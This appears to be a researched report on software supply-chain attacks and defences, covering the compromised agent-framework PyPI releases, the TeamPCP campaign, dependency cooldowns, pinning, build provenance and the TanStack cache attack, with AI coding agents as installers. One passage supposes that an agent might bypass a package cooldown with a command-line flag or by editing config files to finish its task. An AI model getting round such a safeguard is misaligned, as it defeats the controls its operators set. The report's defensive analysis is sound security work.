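The assumption of regular checks fits agents poorly, because they install packages when a task calls for it. If an agent makes fresh installations at random moments, at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance that at least one falls within the window is 1 − e^(−*rD*). An agent that makes one fresh installation a day would have had a 12% chance of picking up axios 1.14.1, close to the result for a daily check. The chance rises to 63% at eight installations a day and 95% at one an hour. The formula applies only to installations that choose versions anew, as when an agent deletes a lockfile to repair a build.

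### A framework that many agents share

Developers often build agents from a framework, a package that supplies the parts agents have in common. One example is Microsoft Agent Framework, whose Python package, agent-framework, gets about 41,000 downloads a week. Microsoft (2026) confirmed that on November 17, 2026, someone uploaded two unauthorized versions of the package to PyPI, both containing code that steals credentials.

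Two compromised versions of agent-framework were available on PyPI for a total of about 39 minutes, based on StepSecurity times relayed by Cornelißen (2026) in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*. Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC, and PyPI quarantined it at 21:06. The attacker uploaded 1.26.2 two minutes later, and PyPI quarantined it at 21:16. By the formula, a 39-minute window exposes 65% of systems that check hourly and under 3% of those that check daily.

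Nobody has published a count of installations. At the package's average rate, there would be about 160 downloads of all versions in 39 minutes, perhaps more because it was afternoon in the United States. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a post for the security company Wiz, reports that the malware sent stolen data to a free web inbox, which captured at most 50 transmissions. The number of victims whose data arrived could be lower, because the malware ran every time Python started and one machine could send data more than once. Some machines may also have sent data that never arrived. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* relays a finding by the security company JFrog that the inbox was rejecting transmissions when JFrog checked it.

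This attack therefore reached far fewer machines than the axios attack, but it was dangerous because of where it ran. The malware searched for cloud passwords, keys to OpenAI's and Hugging Face's services, and build-system credentials, and it read secrets from other programs on the same machine. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, the worst effects are likely to be in build systems, where the malware ran with whatever access the job had.

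The malware could also run when the package was not in use. Its malicious file ended in `.pth`, and Python reads such files from its package folder whenever it starts, so running an unrelated test was enough to trigger it. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) points out that a victim didn't have to be running an AI agent. According to JFrog's analysis, even uninstalling the package with Python's standard tool could trigger the malware again.

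An agent that was already running on November 17 kept its version of the framework and was exposed only if someone rebuilt or reinstalled it during those 39 minutes, so the compromised release didn't reach every agent at once. Container images are a greater risk because they can keep spreading the malware after PyPI has taken the release down. If a build system made an image at 21:00 that evening and a company started 50 agents from it the next day, all 50 would have run the malware. Microsoft advised rebuilding affected environments and replacing any credentials that might have leaked, according to Le Monde Informatique.

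How the attacker got permission to publish is still unexplained. Read notes that the project's repository contained no matching release and that the upload lacked a file that normally accompanies a release, which suggests that someone uploaded it directly to PyPI. PyPI's first quarantine removed a release but left the attacker able to publish another, which KBY Technologies considers the most important detail of the case.

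### Stolen credentials and the TeamPCP campaign

When malware steals a publishing credential, the damage can continue after the first compromised release is taken down. The attacker can use the credential days later on a different project and reach people who never installed the original package.

In March 2026, the group known as TeamPCP spread through several projects, starting with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known vulnerabilities. A scanner is a useful first target because build systems run it automatically, sometimes in jobs that can also read cloud passwords and publishing tokens. A malicious version can copy whatever the job can read each time it runs.

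Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* reports that the Trivy compromise led to several attacks on other projects. The campaign later reached npm through a worm, a program that spreads itself, here using stolen publishing tokens. Tafani-Dereeper names LiteLLM, Telnyx and Checkmarx as the campaign's other targets that month. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets an application use many companies' language models through one interface, so machines that run it tend to hold keys for several of those companies. SANS Institute dates the compromises of four widely used projects to the nine days from March 19 to March 27. Huntress does not say which stolen credential gave access to which project, so its account supports a chain from Trivy to later victims but does not document the step to LiteLLM.

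The axios attack came four days after that period and now appears to be separate from the earlier campaign, although SANS Institute suggested early on that the two might be connected. Tafani-Dereeper judged them unrelated because the attackers' methods differed, and Google attributed the axios attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated North Korean group. Replacing every credential that Trivy could have exposed would not have protected axios, because its attacker got in through a video call.

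A worm speeds up this kind of spread because the attacker does not have to pick each target by hand. Shai-Hulud, which moved through npm in September 2025, searched infected machines for GitHub tokens. It used the tokens to upload the victim's secrets, unencrypted, to GitHub, where people other than its author could find and use them.

Whether such a chain grows depends on how many new publishing credentials each compromised release yields. In a hypothetical case, a release reaches 1,000 build machines, and one in 200 holds a working token that the worm uses to publish. Each compromised release then produces five more, and those five produce 25. If projects replace long-lived tokens with short-lived ones and the share falls to one in 2,000, each release produces an average of 0.5 more, and the chain dies out. A shorter exposure window has a similar effect because fewer machines install each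 release.

Besides removing the bad releases, responders therefore have to revoke the credentials that those releases could have stolen, and do so before the attacker uses them. Cline's attacker published with a token that the company believed it had revoked eight days earlier. Earlier in 2026, an attacker compromised Microsoft's Python package durabletask after stealing a PyPI token. Read's post for Wiz does not link that theft to the agent-framework releases.

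### An orchestrator with 200 agents

When an orchestrator distributes updates, the number of machines that check for them drops to one. This changes how the risk falls.

A hypothetical company runs 200 agents that answer customers' emails. They all use the same skill to look up orders, and the orchestrator checks a public directory for a new version once a day. An attacker takes over the skill and adds an instruction to copy each customer's details to an outside server. The directory removes the new version after three hours.

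The orchestrator's daily check has a 12.5% chance of falling within those three hours. If it does, all 200 agents get the malicious skill; otherwise none do. The average is 25 infected agents. If each agent instead checked the directory itself, once a day at a random time, the average would still be 25. The actual number would usually lie between about 16 and 34, and at least one agent would almost certainly get the malicious skill. A daily check by the orchestrator therefore makes infection much less likely, but any infection reaches every agent. If the orchestrator checks every hour, as a company might want in order to stay current, all 200 agents are certain to be infected.

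The two arrangements also differ in how much warning they give. With separate checks, the first agent would pick up the skill after about seven minutes on average and the rest over the next three hours, so an alert from the first could still protect most of the others. An orchestrator that sends the skill to every agent within a minute leaves no time for an alert to help, unless it updates a few agents first and waits.

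The extra harm from infecting 200 agents instead of one depends on their credentials. If they all use the same key to the same customer database, a single infected agent can leak the whole database, and the other 199 add little to the theft. Slowing the spread is worthwhile when each agent can open only its own customers' records, because each additional infected agent then exposes more customers.

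The orchestrator can help with recovery, since it can send out a clean version as quickly as it sent the bad one. But the company would also have to restore any standing instructions the malicious skill had changed, and trust the orchestrator, which may have read the same skill.

It is not known whether a cascade like this has happened outside a laboratory. The published accounts of axios, Cline and agent-framework trace the malware to installations from public registries, and do not describe an orchestrator passing it on to other agents. Cline comes closest, because an attacker used one AI agent to compromise a release that installed another, but npm distributed that release. The build-system attack described on the AI Village poster, in which one agent triggered a second, was a demonstration. The best-known central pushes that disabled many machines, at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, came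 from faults in conventional automation. A real cascade could also go unreported, because an orchestrator's push to its own agents may leave a record only in the logs of the company that runs it. Public registries, by contrast, publish the time of every release, and several security companies watch them around the clock.

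## Does waiting before taking a new release help, and what does the delay cost?

The compromised releases of axios, Cline and agent-framework each lasted about eight hours or less, so a system that waited a day before taking any new version would have avoided all three. A cooldown is a rule that a release must be public for a set time before a project adopts it. It works without knowledge of the attack because it relies on someone else finding the problem during the wait. But it also delays legitimate releases, including some that fix flaws attackers are already exploiting.

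### How a cooldown works

A project can set a cooldown in its update bot, its package manager or both. Dependabot doesn't open a pull request for a release until the configured delay has passed since publication. Renovate marks the update as "pending" until then.

A package manager applies the rule whenever it chooses versions. Suppose the online shop's payment package released version 2.4.2 yesterday and the shop has set a minimum age of seven days. npm skips 2.4.2 and installs 2.4.1, even though the shop's version range allows both. According to Andrew Nesbitt's survey of package tools, pnpm and Yarn added a minimum-age setting in September 2025, and npm added one in February 2026. The main Python installers and Ruby's Bundler now have one too. Nesbitt found that the setting was still under discussion for Go and Composer, and he found no discussion of it for Maven or Gradle, the main Java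 tools.

A bot's cooldown covers only the updates that the bot proposes. A developer or an agent who runs an install command can still fetch a release that is ten minutes old. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a case that the security company helped investigate during the March 2026 compromise of the Python library LiteLLM. A coding agent decided to update the lockfile of an experimental project, and the update downloaded and ran the malicious release. Unusual load on the system, not monitoring, revealed the infection. A Dependabot cooldown would have had no effect, but the project used uv, a Python package manager with its own age setting. That setting would have kept the release out, since PyPI removed it within hours.

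The package manager's setting also matters for transitive dependencies, which a bot may bring in while updating something else. When Renovate generates an npm lockfile, it passes npm a cutoff date so that npm ignores newer releases throughout the dependency tree. Renovate's *minimum release age* still recommends configuring the package manager as well.

The rule can fail if it checks the wrong date. For build actions, Dependabot uses the date of the commit behind a version label, not the release date. Nesbitt points out that a version committed 100 days ago but released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day cooldown. Git also lets committers set the date of a commit, so an attacker could backdate one.

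Some delays are too short to do much. Visual Studio Code now waits two hours before automatically updating extensions, and it skips the wait for publishers such as Microsoft and OpenAI. By comparison, the compromised Amazon Q extension remained the newest version for about 31 hours.

### The exemption for security fixes

Dependabot's cooldown applies to version updates, which propose a newer release because one exists, but not to security updates, which respond to a published advisory about the version a project already uses. For security updates, Dependabot also runs pnpm and Yarn with a minimum release age of zero, so that the project's own setting doesn't block the fix. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts its cooldown when the version in the lockfile has an advisory against it.

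Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a delay cannot distinguish a maintainer's urgent fix from an attacker's release. Sonatype sells a competing product, but the point is correct. The exemption therefore relies on advisories, and it works only if someone has published one by the time the fix comes out.

Security fixes are often released without being labelled as such. Until an advisory appears, a cooldown holds them back like any other update. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, traced 832 vulnerabilities in Java packages from the fix to its adoption by other projects. They classified 43% of the fixes as silent, meaning that nothing attached to the code change mentioned a vulnerability. Among the silent fixes with complete dates, 82% reached users in a release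 before the US National Vulnerability Database listed the flaw.

### GitHub's three-day default

In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default for Dependabot's version updates. Projects can change the length of the cooldown or opt out (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*).

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* starts with a September 2025 attack in which someone phished an npm maintainer's credentials and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages. Together, these packages get more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malicious code replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses in any browser application that loaded it. npm removed the releases after roughly two hours, which was long enough for an update bot to propose them to many projects.

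GitHub then cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026. It does not name the reviewer, but the count, the years and the examples match a table by daniakash, in *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*. That table tests only a seven-day delay. Its estimates of how long each attack lasted also make it possible to judge a three-day delay:

| Time until removal | Incidents | Three days | Seven days |
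|---|---|---|---|
| Two days or less | 8: axios, Trivy's build action, Nx, reviewdog, Ultralytics, Solana web3.js, Ledger Connect Kit, ua-parser-js | Stops | Stops |
| About three days, or "days" | 2: tj-actions, Gluestack | Uncertain | Stops |
| About five days | 1: torchtriton | Misses | Stops |
| Varied | 2: colors/faker, dependency confusion | Reduces exposure at best | Reduces exposure |
| Weeks or longer, or no malicious release | 8: XZ, event-stream, node-ipc, 3CX, Polyfill.io, Codecov, SolarWinds, Log4Shell | Misses | Misses |

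Waiting seven days before taking a new release would have stopped 11 of the 21 incidents, and waiting three days would have stopped 8 to 10. A wait would not have applied to five of the 21, because four did not involve a package registry and Log4Shell was an accidental flaw. Of the other 16, a seven-day wait would have stopped 69%, and a three-day wait 50% to 63%.

Three of the successes, Trivy, reviewdog and tj-actions, are doubtful. Schneider notes in *Dependency cooldowns* that the Trivy attackers overwrote existing versions. A project already using one of those version labels could get the malicious code without a new release, and a cooldown only delays new releases. The reviewdog and tj-actions incidents also involved build actions, which projects usually refer to by a movable label. Without these three, the count falls to eight incidents for a seven-day delay and six or seven for a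 three-day one. For build actions, pinning to an exact commit is better protection than a delay.

The durations are also rough. The table lists the Nx attack at about a day, but Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) puts it at around four hours. It concludes that a 12-hour wait would have blocked both Nx and axios. The sample also consists of famous incidents, so it leaves out any attack that nobody has noticed. William Woodruff, the developer whose November 2025 post popularized cooldowns, got a similar result from ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week.

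The evidence that some delay helps is clearer than the evidence for any particular length. Most of the benefit comes in the first day or two. Extending the delay from three days to seven would have avoided between one and three more of the 21 incidents.

### Who had adopted cooldowns before the default

Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135, or 9%, had set a cooldown at some point between July 2025 and April 2026. None had dropped it entirely by the end of that period. Three repositories of the package manager Homebrew removed it while their maintainers investigated why Dependabot had stopped opening pull requests, then put it back.

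Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 adoptions whose reasons the researchers could identify. In 43 cases, the project was responding to a linter, a tool that checks files for known mistakes, such as zizmor. The most common delay was seven days, and zizmor warns by default about anything shorter. Projects may therefore have chosen seven days as much because of the linter as because of any estimate of the risk. Tanaka and colleagues say their data do not show that either three or seven days is the best choice.

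Five repositories exempted particular packages. Their reasons included trust in packages from their own organization and the need to patch cryptographic libraries quickly.

These figures describe projects that chose a cooldown before July 2026. Dependabot now applies one by default, and it is unknown how many users have opted out. The default does not cover people and agents who install packages directly. Datadog found in February 2026 that half of the organizations it studied used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

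### If everyone waits

A common objection is that cooldowns work only while other people don't use them. If every project waited a week, nobody would run a malicious release during that week, and its faults would still be undiscovered when projects started using it. Paterson adds a moral objection in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, saying that early adopters become "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" for everyone else (quoted in Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*).

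Woodruff replies that security companies examine new releases whether or not anyone installs them, because they earn money by finding malware quickly. The recent cases mostly support him. Within 15 minutes of publication, Socket flagged the malicious dependency in the axios attack and StepSecurity flagged the Cline release. Neither company waited for a victim to report damage.

Waiting helps less against code that does nothing suspicious at first. Datadog expects patient attackers to keep their malware inactive until the waiting period has passed, and notes that code that doesn't run at installation takes longer to discover.

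The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library included in most Linux systems, is the clearest example. The attacker spent about two years earning the maintainers' trust, and the "2+ years" exposure window listed in the review of 21 incidents is the length of that infiltration. The first release with the backdoor came out in late February 2024. The engineer Andres Freund exposed it about five weeks later, on March 29, after noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time on machines running the new version. A seven-day wait would have ended four weeks before the discovery, and even the fixed 21-day wait that the security company Snyk applies to its automatic upgrades would have been too short. The discovery also depended on somebody running the release early, which is the situation that worries Paterson.

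Paterson would prefer an upload queue, in which the registry itself holds a new version for some days before distributing it. During that time, scanners and volunteers could inspect the version, and the registry could tell all of the package's maintainers that a release was coming. Such a notice could have alerted Cline's team to a release it had not made. Debian already does something similar, normally keeping a new package in its "unstable" collection for two to ten days before moving it to "testing".

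An upload queue would protect users who have never heard of cooldowns. It would need an emergency route for urgent fixes, which an attacker with a maintainer's account could try to use. Woodruff agrees that queues would be better, but doubts that registries can easily take away instant publication now that developers expect it.

### Why pinning direct dependencies can fail

Pinning removes the need to choose a waiting period, because no new version is accepted until someone changes the version number. It works well when a single unpinned reference is the only problem. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which an agent skill included a Python script that named a dependency without a version. The dependency was harmless, or did not yet exist, when a reviewer read the skill. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and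 the next run would install it without any change to the skill's files. Specifying an exact version or using a lockfile would prevent this with almost no effort.

A large application can pin only its direct dependencies, which usually bring in many others. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) measured the consequences for 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories. The median repository had 11 direct production dependencies and 150 transitive ones.

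The researchers used an npm option that chooses packages as if it were an earlier date. For each project, they built one dependency tree from its real settings and another with every direct dependency pinned, and repeated this for five dates over a year. Among other things, they counted the links in each tree that would accept a new release automatically. This number is the attack surface, because a malicious update could enter through any of those links.

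| Average per project | Original settings | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Links that accept new releases | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |

Pinning reduced the average attack surface by about 1%, while the number of vulnerable dependencies rose by 27%.

To find out how the effect varies with size, He and colleagues fitted this model for each measure *M*:

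**ln(*M* + 1) = *a*·*P* + *b*·ln(*N*) + *c*·*P*·ln(*N*) + project effect + time effect**

Here *P* is 1 if the project pins its direct dependencies and 0 if it doesn't, and *N* is the number of packages in its dependency tree. The two effects account for differences between projects and between dates. Pinning changes the left side by *a* + *c*·ln(*N*), so it can help small projects and harm large ones. For the attack surface, the benefit disappears at 498 direct and transitive dependencies, a size that 26% of the GitHub repositories reach.

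The harm comes from how npm resolves version conflicts. If an application pins package A to version 1.2.0 and another of its dependencies requires A at 1.2.5 or later, npm installs both versions. The second copy brings its own dependencies, many of which accept new releases. Without the pin, the application and the other dependency could have shared one copy of A.

These results apply to a project that pins its direct dependencies and leaves them unchanged for a year. They are not evidence against lockfiles, which also fix the versions of transitive dependencies. But a package cannot pass its lockfile on to the projects that use it, and an agent may regenerate the file, as happened in GitGuardian's case. He et al. estimate that pinning inside 100 carefully chosen packages would reduce the average spread of a malicious update across npm by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let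 packages pass on their pinned dependency trees.

A cooldown in the package manager avoids the main weakness of pinning because it can cover every level of the dependency tree and doesn't freeze versions permanently. It also works well with a lockfile, which keeps ordinary installations stable, while the cooldown limits which versions can be added when the lockfile changes.

### The cost of late patching

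Anyone who delays an update keeps running the old version. Once a fix is published, attackers can compare the two versions to find the weakness it repairs. This used to take skill and time, so users had some time to wait before updating.

Language models have left less room to delay updates. Willison (2026) relays an account by Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the OCaml compiler, who shared a patch for discussion and within about ten minutes saw attempts on his website to exploit the flaw. A release would normally have followed in a week or two. Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, argues that flaws which once required deep knowledge of a project may now be within reach of many more people, so exposure windows should be shorter.

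The number of known flaws is also rising quickly. Trinity Cyber's *the vulnerability tsunami* cites FIRST, an incident-response association, which found that disclosures were running 46.3% above a forecast made four months earlier. It also cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 32% of cases.

David A. Wheeler has long argued that organizations must update faster. He was already recommending automated testing and rapid deployment when he directed supply-chain security at the Linux Foundation, according to Vumetric's *What to do about open source vulnerabilities?* (2021). In August 2026 he published *Accelerate Deployment for the Vulnerability Tsunami*, in which he argues that the volume of new vulnerabilities requires faster deployment of updates, according to Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) in *YUL*.

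The exemption for security updates does not fully answer Wheeler's objection, because projects adopt most fixes without treating them as security updates. Hasan and colleagues checked a sample of the pull requests and issues through which projects had adopted a fixed version, and only 7% mentioned the vulnerability. The rest were routine updates, which a cooldown would delay.

But many known flaws are hard to exploit, as He and colleagues point out. If researchers recorded 100,000 flaws in a year and attackers exploited 1% of them, for example, that would still be 1,000 exploited flaws. That number would double if the total doubled and the share stayed the same, so a low percentage is only partly reassuring. It would mean, though, that most updates aren't urgent and that rushing all of them is an inefficient way to get the urgent ones.

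A few days' delay is also small compared with the delays that already exist. In the data from Hasan and colleagues, projects with Dependabot version updates took a median of 10.4 days to adopt a repaired release, while those without Dependabot took 110.6. Projects that use the bot may be better maintained in other ways, so it may not account for the whole difference. But adding three days would raise their median only to 13.4 days. A team that switches off its bot for fear of malicious releases would probably wait much longer for fixes than one that keeps it and adds a cooldown.

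Heffner, in *patch fast let it bake*, recommends splitting updates into two lanes, a fast one for flaws that attackers are known to exploit and a slow one for everything else. PHP's release of October 21, 2026 belongs in the fast lane. It fixed two critical flaws that could let strangers run code on a server. According to the Open Source Security Foundation, PHP powers roughly 70% of websites whose server-side language is known.

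### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes a similar division. It sets security requirements for products with digital elements, a category that includes most software sold in the EU. Annex I requires manufacturers to make it possible to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. Where applicable, these must install automatically by default "within an appropriate timeframe". Users must be able to opt out easily and to postpone an update temporarily.

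The Act also requires manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities without delay, though it doesn't specify a number of days. Where technically feasible, they must provide security updates separately from updates that change a product's functions. A cooldown on routine dependency updates seems compatible with these duties, but a policy that also delayed known security fixes would be hard to defend. Reporting duties began in September 2026, and full compliance is due in December 2027, according to OpenSSF.

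### A worked comparison of the two risks

The calculation below compares the infections that a three-day cooldown prevents with the break-ins it allows. All inputs are illustrative. The 25% chance of installing a compromised release is based on a six-hour exposure window and one check a day.

| Illustrative figure | Internal tool | Public web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised releases per year among its dependencies | 0.2 | 0.2 |
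| Chance of installing one without a cooldown | 25% | 25% |
| Share of those that three days would stop | 80% | 80% |
| **Infections avoided per year** | **0.04** | **0.04** |
| Flaws per year that attackers exploit and can reach | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance of an attack during three extra days | 3% | 50% |
| **Break-ins added per year if every fix waits** | **0.003** | **0.15** |
| **Break-ins added per year if 10% of fixes wait** | **0.0003** | **0.015** |

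For the internal tool, the cooldown prevents 13 times as many incidents as it causes, even if no fix is exempt. For the web shop, a cooldown without an exemption causes almost four times as many incidents as it prevents. The web shop's cooldown prevents more incidents than it causes only if less than about 27% of the important fixes have to wait, so an exemption that lets 90% of them through immediately makes it worthwhile.

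Waiting seven days instead of three changes the balance only slightly. Suppose the longer delay stops 90% of compromised releases instead of 80%, but raises the web shop's chance of an attack during the wait from 50% to 70%. If 10% of fixes wait, the four extra days prevent 0.005 infections a year and add 0.006 break-ins. The internal tool would still benefit.

The calculation treats an infection and a break-in as equally harmful. A team whose build system holds publishing credentials should give infections more weight, because they could spread to its users. The result for a public service depends mainly on how quickly advisories appear. The operator can't control that, but can subscribe to security announcements for the service's most exposed components and approve fixes for them by hand.

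### YUL and the agents that choose old versions

Coding agents may also declare an outdated version because they remember it from training. Sharma and colleagues built YUL to stop agents from adding stale dependencies, which they define as those whose declarations exclude the latest stable release. YUL is a hook that checks each dependency file before the agent saves it and each install command before it runs. If a version is out of date, YUL blocks the action and gives the agent the version to use. It also blocks packages that don't exist.

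The researchers wrote 60 tasks, ten for each of six package systems. Each task described a feature to add without mentioning any dependency. They ran each task three times with the hook and three times without it, using Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Result | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Stale versions without YUL | 42 of 146 runs (29%) | 54 of 139 runs (39%) |
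| The same, leaving out GitHub's build actions | 12 of 116 (10%) | 24 of 109 (22%) |
| Stale choices that YUL corrected | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

Both agents chose an outdated version in every run that involved build actions, for example version 4 of an action that had reached 7.0.1. Build actions have no install command that looks up the newest release, so the agents relied on memory. The study's 29% figure counts versions behind the latest, whether or not they had known vulnerabilities, so it does not measure how many runs were unsafe.

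Neither agent chose a stale version from npm or PyPI, mostly because they used commands that fetch the newest release. The study counts this as good practice, which it is for known flaws, but it would have installed the malicious axios 1.14.1 during the three hours that version was on npm. If an agent had tried to pin the previous, safe version, YUL would have rejected that version and recommended the malicious one.

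YUL's rule therefore conflicts directly with a cooldown. Sharma and colleagues mention cooldowns only as something that lengthens the time a project spends on old versions, and they did not test the two together. A combined hook could apply these steps:

1. List the package's stable releases and set aside any that are younger than the cooldown.
2. Choose the newest of the rest.
3. If an advisory covers that version, choose the release that the advisory names as the fix, whatever its age.
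4. If the fix is younger than the cooldown, ask a person to approve it or run it in a sandbox first.

This rule would still correct an agent that tries to install a two-year-old version, which is where YUL helps most. The agent would miss only releases from the last few days. The package manager needs the same age limit, because YUL allows install commands that name no version, and a version range can resolve to a release that the hook never checked.

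### Whether coding agents respect a cooldown

No published study appears to have tested this. In the simplest case, the agent runs `npm install some-package` and npm selects a version that is old enough, so the agent's attitude doesn't matter. But if the agent asks for an exact version that is too new, the installation fails. Castillo, in *The last shall be (slighly) safer*, warns that such failures make agents "unproductively spin" and advises developers to explain the setting in the agent's standing instructions. A project that used YUL unchanged with a seven-day cooldown could cause this by design, since the hook would require a release that the package manager would block.

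An agent trying to finish its task may also find a way around the limit. Bundler accepts `--cooldown 0` on the command line, and other tools read their limits from files that an agent with write access could edit. The evidence doesn't show how often agents do this. A model may also distrust a correct instruction from a tool. In the YUL experiment, DeepSeek suspected a prompt injection in 9 of its 30 runs with build actions, and in one case it insisted that a real version did not exist. Opus raised no such suspicion, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to Claude Code, because it labels the message as coming from a hook and tells the model to treat hooks as speaking for the user.

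A company can make the waiting period harder to bypass by enforcing it on an internal package mirror that hides new releases and that the agent cannot reconfigure. The company also has to block the agent's access to public registries. GitGuardian warns that an agent may use a public index even where the company normally uses a private one.

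## Can signatures and build records expose a compromised update?

A cooldown works only if someone finds the problem during the wait. A build record can expose some compromised updates immediately, because a release that an attacker uploads by hand may lack the signed record that the project's earlier releases carried. This check fails if the attacker takes over the build process, because the process then issues a genuine record for a malicious release. That happened to the JavaScript project TanStack in May 2026, and by September malicious releases from at least three other projects had carried valid records. The evidence comes from ordinary registries and build systems, and AI agents appear in it only as installers.

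### What each mechanism proves

A **checksum** is a hash of a file. When the online shop installs version 2.4.2 of its payment package, the package manager hashes the download and compares the result with the hash in the registry or the lockfile. A match proves that the shop received the intended file, but not that the file is safe, since a malicious release has a correct checksum too.

A maintainer creates a **publisher's signature** by signing a file with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly that file. Maven Central, the main Java registry, requires such a signature on every file (Santos-Grueiro, 2026, *A Difference Without a Distinction*). npm signs releases with its own key, which proves only that a file came from npm.

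**Provenance** is a record that links a release to its source code and build run. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for what the record must contain and how well the build system must protect it. Sigstore, a free public service, lets a build job sign the record without a permanent key. The build system gives the job a short-lived, signed identity token that identifies its repository and workflow (the file containing the job's instructions). Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that the job uses to sign the record and that expires within minutes.

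**Trusted publishing** uses the same kind of token to log in to the registry. A maintainer configures npm once with the repository and workflow that may publish the package. When that workflow runs, npm exchanges the workflow's identity token for a publishing credential that lasts minutes. Trusted publishing became generally available on npm in July 2025 and adds provenance automatically unless the maintainer opts out (GitHub, 2025).

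**The Update Framework** (TUF) protects a registry's list of files by dividing the signing among separate keys. One key signs the files' hashes, another signs the list of current versions, and a third frequently renews a timestamp. A root key, which the operator keeps offline, determines which other keys are valid. The operator can also require several signatures for important changes, so an attacker can't make them with one key stolen from a server. Each signed list has an expiry date, after which the shop's software rejects it. This stops an attacker from hiding a security fix indefinitely by sending the shop last month's list.

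| Mechanism | Stops an attacker who | Fails against an attacker who |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum in a lockfile | Swaps the file behind a recorded version | Publishes a new version |
| Publisher's signature | Has the registry account but not the key | Has the key as well |
| Provenance | Uploads a release by hand, if users require the record | Runs code inside the project's build |
| Trusted publishing | Looks for stored publishing tokens, if the project has revoked them | Runs code inside the project's build |
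| TUF | Controls a mirror or steals one of the server's keys | Uploads through a maintainer's account |

### The check before an installation

A hook or a build job could run these steps before it installs a release:

1. Hash the file and confirm that a validly signed record covers that hash.
2. Compare the repository, workflow and branch in the record with the expected ones.
3. Find the source commit and confirm that it belongs to the project's release branch.
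4. Confirm that the build run finished successfully.
5. Compare the record with those of earlier releases. If it is missing or has changed, refuse the release until a person has looked at it.

The expected values, like the hook itself, must be somewhere the agent can't change them. If the project has never used a package, someone also has to establish which repository is genuine.

The package manager pnpm has offered a simple version of the fifth step since November 2025. Its optional "no-downgrade" rule blocks any version with weaker evidence than an earlier version of the same package. The rule ranks trusted publishing highest, then provenance alone, then no record.

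Santos-Grueiro tested pnpm's rule on 12 attacks, from 2018 to the axios attack of 2026, in which someone published with stolen credentials. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. It can't flag a release if no earlier release had a build record, and in a wider count of npm malware advisories since April 2023, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had one. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases.

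Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers, with the access they had, could also have gotten 15 of the 17 flagged releases past the rule by adding evidence. The rule checks the kind of record but not which repository it names, so a record from the attacker's own repository could satisfy it.

Comparing the names as well would close that gap, but a strict comparison raises too many alarms. Among packages with at least two releases signed through Sigstore, 75.8% would trigger an alert at some point, largely because the signer's identity includes a branch or tag that changes from release to release. A workable rule would require the same repository and workflow each time and accept only the project's usual release branches and version tag pattern.

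Even pnpm's looser rule blocks legitimate software. It stopped the installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures. It was a security fix that maintainers had published by hand for an older version line. Comparing releases only within the same line would allow semver 6.3.1, but it would also have allowed the malicious axios 0.30.4.

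A missing build record is a reason to stop and investigate, but it doesn't prove an attack. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, calls publishing from a maintainer's own computer with strong two-factor login the most secure option today. Projects that follow this advice will publish legitimate releases without a build record.

### TanStack: a genuine record for a malicious release

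TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in about six minutes. The malware stole cloud passwords and other credentials, and tried to spread to other packages that the victim maintained. TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) explains how the attacker published these versions without stealing an npm token.

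One of TanStack's build jobs measured how proposed changes affected the size of the code. It ran automatically on pull requests from strangers, and it shared a cache with the release job. The attacker opened a pull request containing malicious code, and the job ran it. The malicious code saved tampered files to the cache under the name the release job would look up. Two minutes later the attacker reversed the changes and closed the pull request, which now looked empty.

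Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job loaded the tampered files, which found the job's identity token in the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. According to npm's documentation, the tokens used in trusted publishing "cannot be extracted or reused", but the attacker extracted one. Cline switched to publishing with provenance after its own cache attack, but that change alone would not protect it from an attack like this one.

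According to SLSA (2026), the project behind the standard, the TanStack records listed the correct repository, workflow and branch, and users could not tell them from the records of legitimate releases. Of the five steps above, only the fourth would have revealed a problem, because the malware had broken the project's tests and both build runs failed. The job skipped its publishing step, but the malware published anyway. Linsley considers this luck, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first releases.

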